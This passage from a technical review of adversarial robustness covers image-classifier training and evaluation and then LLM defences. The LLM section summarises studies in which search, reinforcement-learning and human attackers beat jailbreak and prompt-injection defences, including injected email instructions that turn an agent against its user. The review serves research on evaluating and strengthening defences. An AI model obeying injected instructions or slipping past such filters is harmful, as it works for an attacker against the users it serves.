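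The margin example is consistent with this. A step of 1.25, cut off at the edge of the budget, exposes the error from about 16% of random starting points. In all these cases, the final perturbation is less than 0.55 of the budget.

Catastrophic overfitting is an optimisation error, despite its name, because the model resists one attack but not another on the same images. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes it from robust overfitting, a gradual fall in robust accuracy on test images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that preventing catastrophic overfitting still left slight robust overfitting, so the two problems need separate remedies.

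### Gradient masking

A model has masked gradients if damaging inputs exist but its gradients do not lead an attack to them. One cause is excessive confidence, which shrinks the gradients. For a two-class logistic loss, the gradient with respect to the margin $m$ has size $1/(1+e^m)$, which is 0.27 at a margin of 1 and about two billionths at a margin of 20. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so shrinkage alone doesn't affect it until the computer rounds the gradient to zero. But a gradient of any size can make FGSM fail if it points in an unhelpful direction.

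Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the onset of masking in a network trained with FGSM by saving the weights every 100 updates. Between two checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00. A three-step PGD attack also failed to reveal the problem, because accuracy under it rose to 86%.

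Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which remained robust during the collapse, and measured the training loss and accuracy along a straight path from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the whole path, but accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by 69–77%. Minimising the training loss, which is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, therefore did almost nothing to pull the weights back.

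The cosine, measured every 50 updates, fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 updates before robustness collapsed. This warning did not show up in measurements taken once per epoch.

### Current remedies

One group of remedies keeps the loss surface simple enough for a single step. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, which penalizes low gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at a radius of 32, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM.

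Other methods change the attack. *SORA* (2026) describes randomised starts and step sizes that adapt during training. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes penalising "abnormal" adversarial examples, on which the search lowers the loss instead of raising it. A few such examples appear before the collapse, and suppressing them prevented the collapse in the experiments.

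Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty methods using the same networks, data and training schedule. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, with changes of up to 8. Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes) are harder datasets. NuAT penalises differences between a model's outputs on original and attacked images, and LIET removes label information during training. The last row shows a later method by Pan.

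| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 33 min |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 49 min |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 min |
| Multi-step PGD, averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 min |
| Single step with reset | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% | 63 min |

FGSM scores above zero here because the benchmark keeps the version of each model that did best against ten-step PGD on held-out images, usually one from before the collapse.

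The best single-step methods now match multi-step training with about half the computation or less, but a method that works on one dataset may not work on another, as the figures for NuAT show. Results can also differ between runs. ELLE, which encourages a locally linear loss, averaged 32.5% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25.3 percentage points over three runs. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took longer than multi-step PGD training and produced a less robust model.

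Pan's method uses the averaged weights as a backup. After each epoch, it tests the model with ten-step PGD on held-out images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best so far, it replaces the current weights with their average. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this rule, and none of four did with it. Raising the threshold from 8 to 10 points lowered one run's final accuracy from 50.6% to 7.9%. The rule doesn't work for plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights drift too.

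Four successful runs are weak evidence, since Pan calculates that the true failure rate could still be as high as 53%. The rule also depends on ten-step PGD, which gives only another lower bound. In one collapsed run, accuracy under that attack stayed high on the held-out images even though the model was no longer robust on the test images.

### Returns from a longer search

Mądry and colleagues tested whether a more thorough search would find stronger attacks by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images. The final points were far apart, but their losses were similar and none was exceptionally high. The margin example has the same structure on a small scale, with low points of −1.07 near $t=0.71$ and −0.93 near $t=-0.70$. Mądry and colleagues concluded that other attacks relying only on gradients were unlikely to do much better than PGD, though they could not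 rule out isolated points with a much higher loss.

Longer attacks still found more errors in their finished networks. The CIFAR-10 network, trained with seven steps, was 56.1% accurate under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. The seven-step attack therefore had an optimisation error of at least 4.2 percentage points. On MNIST, accuracy was 93.2% under 40 steps, 91.8% under 100 steps, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts.

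During training, the first few extra attack steps improve robustness the most. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that ten-step PGD training gave about 5 points more robust accuracy than FGSM with a random start at a radius of 8, and about 8 points more at a radius of 16 (30.7% against 22.2%). The loss can curve more within a larger ball, so a single step is worse at finding the strongest attack.

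Training with attacks of more than ten steps adds little robustness. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, used 10 to 40 steps, each a sixth of the radius, and obtained very similar robustness, although the 40-step attack required about four times as much computation as the 10-step one.

### Measuring how well the search has done

The loss at the end of an attack does not show how close the attack came to the maximum, because the maximum differs from image to image. Wang and colleagues proposed a score that uses the gradient at the final point $z$:

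$$c(z)=\max_{z'\in S(x)}\big\langle z'-z,\;\nabla_z L(\theta,z,y)\big\rangle$$

The score is how much the loss would still rise if the attack could move anywhere in the set and the gradient stayed constant. It is never negative, and it is zero when no small move within the set would raise the loss, to a first approximation. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ it is easy to compute:

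$$c(z)=\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_z L\rVert_1-\langle z-x,\nabla_z L\rangle$$

In the margin example, with the negative margin as the loss, the score is 31.8 at FGSM's endpoint $t=1$, correctly identifying it as a bad solution. The score is 2.05 at $t=0.5$ and zero at the worst point. But it is also zero at the shallower low point near $t=-0.70$, and only 0.1 at the unaltered input, where the slope is almost zero. A model with vanishing gradients would get a low score everywhere.

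Wang and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their convergence proof by assuming that the loss has a single peak in the set. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, PGD examples with lower scores did fool the model more often. PGD had already taken ten steps to increase the loss on those examples, so few of them would have been stuck near the start in a region where the loss is flat.

Using the score, they found that PGD solved the inner maximisation better at epoch 10 than at epoch 60 or 100. They suspected that such strong attacks were harmful early in training, so they used FGSM for the first 20 epochs and PGD afterwards. The final model was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout. They suggest that training on very hard examples too early may keep a network from learning useful features. A weak attack is less risky at that stage because an untrained network already has high gradient alignment,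 which Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured at 0.85 in their ResNet-18.

Wang and colleagues then strengthened the attack gradually during training. Their method stops PGD on an image once the score is below a threshold, which falls from 0.5 at the start of training to zero by epoch 100 of 120. On a small CIFAR-10 network, this raised accuracy under twenty-step PGD from 40.0% to 42.4% and accuracy on unaltered images from 66.3% to 72.2%. On the larger network that Mądry and colleagues had used, accuracy under PGD rose from 45.8% to 48.7%, but accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack rose only from 46.8% to 47.3%. Part of the gain may therefore be specific to PGD.

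### When an optimal attack gives a harmful update

Mądry and colleagues justified the weight update by claiming, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that a step against the gradient at any worst-case input lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023) that the corollary is false even when the loss is smooth and the attack is optimal.

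Let $\varphi(\theta)$ be the highest loss in the set, and $Z^*(\theta)$ the collection of all inputs that reach it. Danskin's theorem gives the rate at which $\varphi$ changes as the weights move in a direction $\gamma$:

$$D_\gamma\varphi(\theta)=\max_{z^*\in Z^*(\theta)}\big\langle\gamma,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,z^*,y)\big\rangle$$

If only one input is worst, the usual update moves in a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. If several inputs tie, a direction is sure to lower the worst-case loss only if it lowers the loss at all of them.

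Cevher, one of the paper's co-authors, presents the counterexample in the talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. The model has a single weight $\theta$, the attacker chooses $\delta$ between −1 and 1, and the loss is $\theta\delta$, so the worst-case loss is $|\theta|$. At $\theta=0$, every $\delta$ gives a loss of zero, so every choice is optimal. If the attack returns $\delta=1$, the gradient is 1 and the update moves $\theta$ to $-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The worst-case loss rises from 0 to $\eta$, however small $\eta$ is.

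In that case $\theta=0$ was already the best value, so no update could have helped. With two weights, the usual update can raise the worst-case loss even when another update would lower it. Suppose two attacks produce the losses $1+a+3b$ and $1+a-3b$, which tie at $a=b=0$. A step against the first loss's gradient lowers $a$ by $\eta$ and $b$ by $3\eta$. The first loss falls by $10\eta$, but the second rises by $8\eta$. Lowering only $a$ by $\eta$ would have reduced both losses by $\eta$.

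Latorre and colleagues proposed Danskin's Descent Direction, which collects several attacks on the same training example and combines their gradients to lower the worst loss as steeply as possible. In the two-weight example, it averages the two gradients and so changes only $a$.

Near-ties are probably common in practice. Cevher reports that PGD runs from different starting points end at well-separated perturbations with similar losses, as Mądry and colleagues had found. But later updates can undo some of the harm. In the same example, the next search would return the second attack, and the update on that attack would bring $b$ back to zero and leave both losses $2\eta$ lower than at the start.

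In experiments on CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (a common technique that rescales values inside the network) gained robustness faster early in training with their method. With the more usual combination of batch normalisation and ReLU units, which have a kink at zero, PGD training still did better. They say current theory cannot explain this.

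A suboptimal attack can also stall training, because the gradient at a wrongly chosen input may be zero (*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, 2023). Training may fail even when both halves of the problem are solved exactly. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that a linear classifier and an attacker that take turns making their best response to each other may never settle, although a stable and robust solution exists.

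Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, proved that PGD converges in two-layer networks when the attacker maximises a modified loss. Their guarantee for the whole training process also requires linearly separable data.

### A high loss without an error

The defender cares about errors, but PGD usually maximises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right class. An input with a higher cross-entropy is not always a more successful attack. Suppose the first of three classes is correct and the attacker can produce two inputs:

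| Input | Model's probabilities | Cross-entropy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.92 | Correct |
| Second | 0.45, 0.55, 0.00 | 0.80 | Wrong |

A perfect search for the highest cross-entropy returns the first input and misses the error.

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) therefore gives the attacker and the defender different objectives. For each wrong class, the attacker looks for the input on which that class's score most exceeds the right class's score, then keeps the one with the largest gap. If any input in the set causes an error, an exact search finds one. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, which is easier to train with than a count of errors. In Cevher's account of the experiments, training this way avoided robust overfitting. The disadvantage is that the attacker must search separately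 for every wrong class, which means nine searches per image on CIFAR-10.

### Limits on exact search

A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. If we fix which units are active, the network is a linear function, and finding the worst input in an $\ell_\infty$ ball is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. But $n$ units have $2^n$ activity patterns, which is about a million for 20 units and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300.

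A good solver can rule out many patterns at once, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite proofs that finding the optimal attack is NP-hard. An efficient algorithm for every ReLU network would also make it possible to efficiently solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. The result concerns the hardest cases, so a particular network may be easier. Researchers have verified some small adversarially trained networks exactly.

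Results from cryptography also imply that, under standard assumptions, a model can fail on inputs that no efficient search can find, even with full access to the model's weights. Adversarial training cannot correct these failures if it has to find the inputs first.

### Upper bounds in place of a search

A defender can avoid the search by computing an upper bound on the worst loss and training the model to lower that bound instead. If the bound is low, the worst loss is low too. Certified defences such as interval bound propagation work this way.

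But the bound may be far too pessimistic. A safer version of the earlier model has the margin $1-0.1t-2t^2(1-t^2)$. Its true minimum is about 0.43, so the model never errs. Interval arithmetic starts from the range of $t$ and bounds $t^2$ and $1-t^2$ each between 0 and 1. It then treats them as independent, although they can't both be 1, and gives a lower bound on the margin of $1-0.1-2=-1.1$, which is too low to certify the model.

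Splitting the range of $t$ into eight pieces of width 0.25 solves the problem here. Between 0.75 and 1, for example, $t^2$ is at most 1 and $1-t^2$ is at most 0.4375, so the margin is at least 0.025, and the bounds for the other pieces are higher. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values instead of one. Splitting the range of each into eight would produce $8^{3072}$ pieces, so practical methods must use looser bounds or split only where it helps most.

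Training on a loose bound also forces the model to avoid errors that no real input would cause, which can lower its accuracy. Wong and colleagues wrote in 2020 that certified guarantees had not matched the robustness that adversarial training achieved in tests, and that both approaches often made training about ten times as slow. Randomised smoothing also slows prediction, because each prediction takes many runs of the model.

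### Relaxed adversarial training

AI safety researchers have proposed another method, called relaxed adversarial training, that avoids searching for actual inputs. In one version, the attacker searches over descriptions of inputs, such as "a message with a valid administrator's signature". Even if the attacker can't forge the signature, the defender can estimate how likely the model is to misbehave if such a message arrives, and train it to behave well in that case.

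Another version searches over the model's internal states. Let $h(z)$ be the list of numbers that a layer of the network computes from an input $z$, and let the attacker choose any state in a set $H(x)$ that contains $h(z)$ for every $z$ in $S(x)$. Because every real attack corresponds to a state in $H(x)$, the highest loss over $H(x)$ is at least the highest loss over $S(x)$. Researchers apply this idea to language models by changing their embeddings or activations.

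The relaxed search can be much easier. Suppose the model in the first margin example computes $u=t^2$ and $v=1-t^2$ internally, so that its margin is $1-0.1t-8uv$. The attacker may now set $t$ anywhere between −1 and 1, and $u$ and $v$ anywhere between 0 and 1. From the unaltered input, where $t=0$, $u=0$ and $v=1$, one full-size step raises $t$ and $u$ to 1 and leaves $v$ unchanged. The margin there is −7.1, the lowest in the relaxed set, whereas FGSM on the original input found no error.

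No input produces that state, however, because $u$ and $v$ always add to 1. Training against such states may reduce the model's accuracy to protect against attacks that cannot occur, as with malware feature vectors that match no program. If $H(x)$ is too small, it may also leave out states that real attacks can produce.

In a deep network, the search over internal states is approximate. The loss it finds is a lower bound on the relaxed maximum, which is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, so the measured loss may be above or below the true value. Relaxed training may expose failures that a search over inputs would miss, but a low relaxed loss does not guarantee robustness without a proof that covers all of $H(x)$.

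## Judging whether the strongest attack has been found

A low loss under attack can mean that the model is robust or that the search was poor. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that a critic needs only one working attack to refute a claim of robustness, while the defender has to show that no attack works. Finding a stronger attack raises the lower bound on the worst-case risk, but failed attacks leave it unchanged, however many are tried.

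In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have a less than 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, but an attacker who searches for one may find it. They add that attacks often fail only because the person running them made a correctable mistake. Such mistakes are hard to catch, especially for someone who has just spent months building the defence.

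A weak attack is therefore informative mainly when it succeeds. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered images with a 2016 technique, PGD on publicly available models, and showed them to six commercial AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to make the models misidentify people or accept forbidden images, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%. They present these figures as a lower bound on what an attacker can do because the technique is so basic.

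### Adaptive attacks

An attacker designs or optimises an adaptive attack against a particular defence. Athalye and colleagues also require that the attacker sees the complete defence before starting and that only the threat model restricts the attacker. The first requirement follows the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 rule that a system should stay secure even if the opponent knows how it works. The second also protects the defender, because an attack outside the threat model does not refute the defender's claim. If the designers claim only that a model withstands $\ell_2$ changes of up to 1.5, a successful attack of another kind may show only that the defence has limited practical use.

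Testing with attacks fixed in advance overstates robustness because their inventors tuned them on earlier defences. A new defence may stop them merely by masking its gradients. Carlini and colleagues also warn against testing a model only with the attack used to train it, even if that attack was the strongest known, because it is probably no longer the strongest against a model trained to resist it.

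A limit on the attacker's computing time can hide the same weakness. Athalye and colleagues count two models as equally robust if an attack succeeds equally often on both, even if it takes ten seconds on one and one second on the other.

### Broken defences, 2018 to 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference, whose designers all claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge. Seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. One of the six, PixelDefend, tries to clean an image before classifying it. Its reported accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 46%, and the new attack reduced it to 9%. Another defence randomly resizes and pads each image. Its designers had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible, but that kind of attack lowered accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

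The two defences that held up were both forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' method kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The other, cascade adversarial training, kept about 15% at half the attack budget, but its designers had not claimed much more.

Adversarial training against a weak attack did not make thermometer encoding a robust defence. The encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, so an attacker has no ordinary gradient to follow. Its designers built a special attack for it, trained against that attack and reported 80% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

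Designers responded by testing their own defences harder. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defence papers with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They broke all thirteen of the recent defences they selected, although nearly all had been tested with adaptive attacks. Most were no more robust than a baseline model.

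Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. Many designers had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had built needlessly complicated attacks, or had maximised a loss that could peak without the model making an error. Tramèr and colleagues also found several defences that, when combined with adversarial training, were less robust than adversarial training alone, again because the training attack was too weak.

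Tramèr and colleagues wrote to the designers of all thirteen defences before publishing. One group did not reply, and the others acknowledged that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody had yet shown the underlying ideas to work, not that the ideas are worthless. They also argue that no single attack would have broken all thirteen defences and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

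### AutoAttack

An automatic test can still raise the minimum standard. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings, so the tester has nothing to tune. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve the step size when progress stalls. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks on it fail.

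The two versions of PGD differ in the loss they maximise. One uses cross-entropy. The other uses a variant of the following loss, where $z_i$ is the model's score for class $i$, $y$ is the right class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Suppose the scores are 10 for the right class and 8 and 4 for two others. The loss is the gap between the first and second scores divided by the gap between the first and third, with a minus sign, which gives $-2/6$, or about −0.33. If the designer multiplies every score by 100, the model gives the same answers and the loss is still −0.33, but the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes and an attack that follows it stops moving. One defence kept 89.5% accuracy under the version of PGD that used cross-entropy and 0% under the version that used this loss.

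Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models, not counting those that use randomness. It found lower accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one model. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. For the exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the original designers had used an attack with 180 restarts, which needed far more computation. The accuracy of the 2017 CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.0% to 44.0%, while that of one MNIST defence fell from 64.3% to zero. Several defences whose designers had claimed record robustness were weaker than the 2017 network.

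Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Researchers came to treat it as the standard measure, so designers again had a fixed test to design their defences around.

### Defences that divert the standard attack

*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a type of defence whose robustness AutoAttack badly overestimates. The defence gives a model for $K$ classes $2K$ outputs, so that each real class $y$ has a matching "dummy" class, $y+K$. The model is trained to label unaltered images of a frog "frog" and attacked ones "dummy frog". When the model is in use, either label counts as "frog".

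AutoAttack aims for any output that scores higher than the right class:

$$z_y<\max_{i\neq y}z_i$$

To cause a real error, an attack has to make some other class score higher than both partners:

$$\max(z_y,z_{y+K})<\max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}}z_i$$

Suppose an attack has brought the scores to 2 for "frog", 5 for "dummy frog" and 3 for "truck". The first condition holds but the second does not, and the system still answers "frog". Training has made raising the dummy class's score the easiest way to satisfy the first condition, so the attack uses up its budget on changes that don't alter the answer.

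A leading defence of this type had 58.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but only 29.5% under an attack by Yu and colleagues that aims at the second condition. In another test the figures were 56.8% and 26.4%. The set of permitted changes was the same throughout, so the whole difference is due to optimisation error in the standard test. Their attack is specific to dummy classes, and a different defence design could require a different attack.

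### Signs that a search is too weak

Some failures of this kind can be detected from the results. Athalye et al. and Carlini et al. list checks that compare an attack with another that should be weaker or stronger.

- More steps should never help the defender. An attacker who takes a hundred steps can keep the best input found along the way, including the one after the first step. If a one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack, the longer search is stuck or faulty. If doubling the number of steps still finds new errors, the search has not finished. Some defences have required a million steps.
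- Transferred attacks should not beat direct ones. An attacker with full access to a model can do everything that an attacker without access can do, including attacking a similar model and reusing the results. If the reused attacks work better, the direct search is missing errors. The designers of thermometer encoding had published this sign themselves: accuracy was 80% under their direct attack but 67% under attacks made for another model.
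- Random guessing should not find errors that a gradient-based search misses. A gradient should at least point to nearby errors, so if 100,000 random samples do better, the gradient is misleading.
- A larger budget should help the attacker, and an unlimited one should always succeed. The smaller set lies inside the larger one. With no limit at all, the attacker can simply submit a picture of something else. A reported accuracy above chance must also be wrong if the budget is large enough to turn every picture grey.

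Another check is to remove the defence, or fix its random choices, and run the same attack again. If the attack cannot fool the unprotected model, its failure against the protected one is not evidence that the defence works.

Carlini and colleagues say that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient. Each check can reveal that a search is weak, but a search that passes all of them may still be weak, because two attacks may miss the same adversarial examples. A sound defence can also fail a check. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, the random search in AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 88.6%, while both versions of PGD reduced it only to 90.6%. This suggests some gradient masking, but the network is still fairly robust.

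Sometimes careful attackers fail, and it remains unclear whether a stronger attack would succeed. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tried several adaptive attacks on ImageNet classifiers defended by compressing and then reconstructing each image before classifying it. The attacks could change pixel values by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. One pair of compression methods differed mainly in how realistic the reconstructed images looked. Under attack, a classifier kept 0.02% accuracy with the less realistic method and 6.65% with the more realistic one. With another method, whose realism could be adjusted, accuracy was 8.6% at the less realistic setting and 21.2% at the more realistic one.

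Räber and colleagues argue that gradient masking does not explain the difference, because it remained when they replaced the compression step's gradients with those of a smooth approximation. But their attacks took only ten steps by default, and Carlini and colleagues expect a direct attack on such images to need up to 100 or 1,000 steps. A longer or better search might remove the difference. Even if it doesn't, the more realistic methods leave most attacked images misclassified.

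### Twelve defences for language models

Researchers who moved from images to language models often went back to fixed tests, either reusing published collections of old attacks or running general-purpose search algorithms with little computing power. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve defences of four kinds. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts a user writes to get a model to produce content its developers want it to refuse. The others were meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent serve the attacker instead of the user.

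- Three defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a protective passage that its designers optimised against known attacks.
- Three train the model on examples of attacks: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
- Four use a separate model as a filter: Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor.
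- Two rely on a secret. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a hidden key while it reads the suspect text, and treats a failure as a sign of attack. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions.

Nasr and colleagues considered four classes of attacker and, for each defence, chose the attackers they thought most likely to succeed. Gradient-based attackers work roughly as PGD does, but text consists of separate units, so a small step rarely produces real words. The team found this class unreliable and used it only against RPO. Reinforcement-learning attackers are language models trained with rewards for successful attacks. Search-based attackers use a language model to revise the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per case. The fourth class consisted of more than 500 people in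 an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

The designers of most of the twelve defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues exceeded 90% against most of the twelve. The table gives results on AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which agents handle messages, files and travel bookings. The fixed attack is a template that comes with AgentDojo. The last column shows how many ordinary user tasks the agent completed.

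| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | User tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
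| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. Testing a defence on that model with only the fixed attack would therefore have shown perfect protection, whether or not the defence worked. PIGuard resisted attacks best with Gemini, but the agent then completed only about half as many tasks.

The three defences that relied on training did no better than the rest. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded in every test against StruQ and against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, but the search attack reached 96%. MetaSecAlign's training did slow the attacker somewhat, raising the median number of queries before the first success from 14 for the original model to 37.

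All three sets of designers had prepared their attack examples with fixed rules or earlier searches. Nasr and colleagues compare this to early work on images, where training on precomputed or weak attacks also failed. On images, only training that searches for new attacks against the current model has produced real robustness, and only to the kinds of attack in that search. The result is therefore evidence against training on a fixed collection of attacks, but it doesn't show how well adversarial training with such a search works for language models.

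The defences based on secrets show how much an attacker's knowledge of the defence can matter. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search attack beat MELON 76% of the time without any information that MELON was in use, and 95% of the time with a full description of it. Data Sentinel's designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the reinforcement-learning attacker got past it in every case.

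Human attackers were the most successful. Contestants beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting alone. On 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, people as a group succeeded in every one and the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario while the search ran once. Only three individuals attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

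Nasr and colleagues used different tests for different defences, so the scores do not form a ranking. They expect that a larger budget would also defeat GPT-5 Mini, but they did not show it. They also left out defences in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text, because their attacks could not succeed against these in most of the scenarios. Such defences suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it knows what to do.

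### Scoring success

An image classifier's answer can be checked against a label, but in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that language models lack such a test because nobody has formally defined a harmful answer. Early studies searched the model's reply for set phrases. Later ones asked another language model to judge the reply, but many of these judges count any reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless or useless. People also have trouble judging replies, since someone without expertise cannot easily tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. It is also unclear what should count as an attack, since a user can supply a harmful passage and ask the model to repeat it.

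Errors in judging can favour either the attacker or the defender. Suppose 100 attacks draw harmful answers from a model, and a judge recognises 90 of those answers as harmful. If the defender installs a filter that works much like the judge, it blocks those 90 attacks and lets the other 10 through. The judge rates the answers to those 10 as harmless, so the measured success rate is zero although the true rate is 10%.

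An automated attacker may also learn to exploit the score. In Nasr and colleagues' tests against StruQ, the attacker had to make the model output a particular phrase. It learned to repeat a phrase many times, which earned a high score because language models tend to echo repeated text, but showed little about the defence. The researchers therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand. With prompt injection, the outcome is often easier to verify, since a simulated email account records whether the agent sent the message. Even there, automatic scoring sometimes failed, and human judges had to settle contestants' appeals.

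Tests of a defence should also measure how useful the model remains, because a model that refuses everything is safe from jailbreaks. Companies change their models without notice, so a second team may not be able to repeat a test on the same system.

Rando and colleagues also consider two arguments for more optimism. The first is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones, which many researchers regard as progress. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks but see little improvement against the strongest ones. The second is that stopping jailbreaks should be easier than making image classifiers robust, because a model should never explain how to build a bomb, while a classifier has to give the right answer for each image. They reply that a user can split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, so it is hard even to define what the model must never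 say.

Defenders can also argue that a model need not withstand every attack if several layers of protection make successful attacks rare. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are easy to install and stop some unskilled attackers. Rando and colleagues accept that layered systems have protected users, but warn that complicated and secret systems are harder for outsiders to test. They recommend that researchers who want to measure progress study smaller problems with exact definitions, like the ones norm balls provided for images.

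## Attacks that training did not include

AutoAttack and adaptive attacks test how well a model withstands the manipulations that its designers assumed. They don't measure how well it withstands unforeseen attacks, meaning types that training did not include. Researchers estimate this by training a model against some types of attack and testing it with others.

### Unforeseen attacks on image classifiers

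Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 classifiers on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They reserved six attacks for testing models trained against $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ changes. One makes $\ell_1$ changes, Elastic warps the image, JPEG alters its compressed form, and Fog, Snow and Gabor cover parts of it with fog, snowflakes or patterned noise. A search adjusts each distortion to cause an error, so light snow chosen this way causes more errors than heavy random snow.

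Raw accuracies are hard to compare across attacks of different strengths. Kang and colleagues therefore divided a model's accuracy under attack $A$ by the best accuracy that adversarial training against $A$ itself can reach, adding up over six sizes of distortion:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the tested model's accuracy and $\mathrm{ATA}$ is the best accuracy among the specialists. A score of 50 means the model is half as accurate as models trained for that attack. The last column of the table averages the scores for the six reserved attacks.

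| Trained against (budget) | Unaltered images | Score against $\ell_\infty$ | Mean score, six reserved attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
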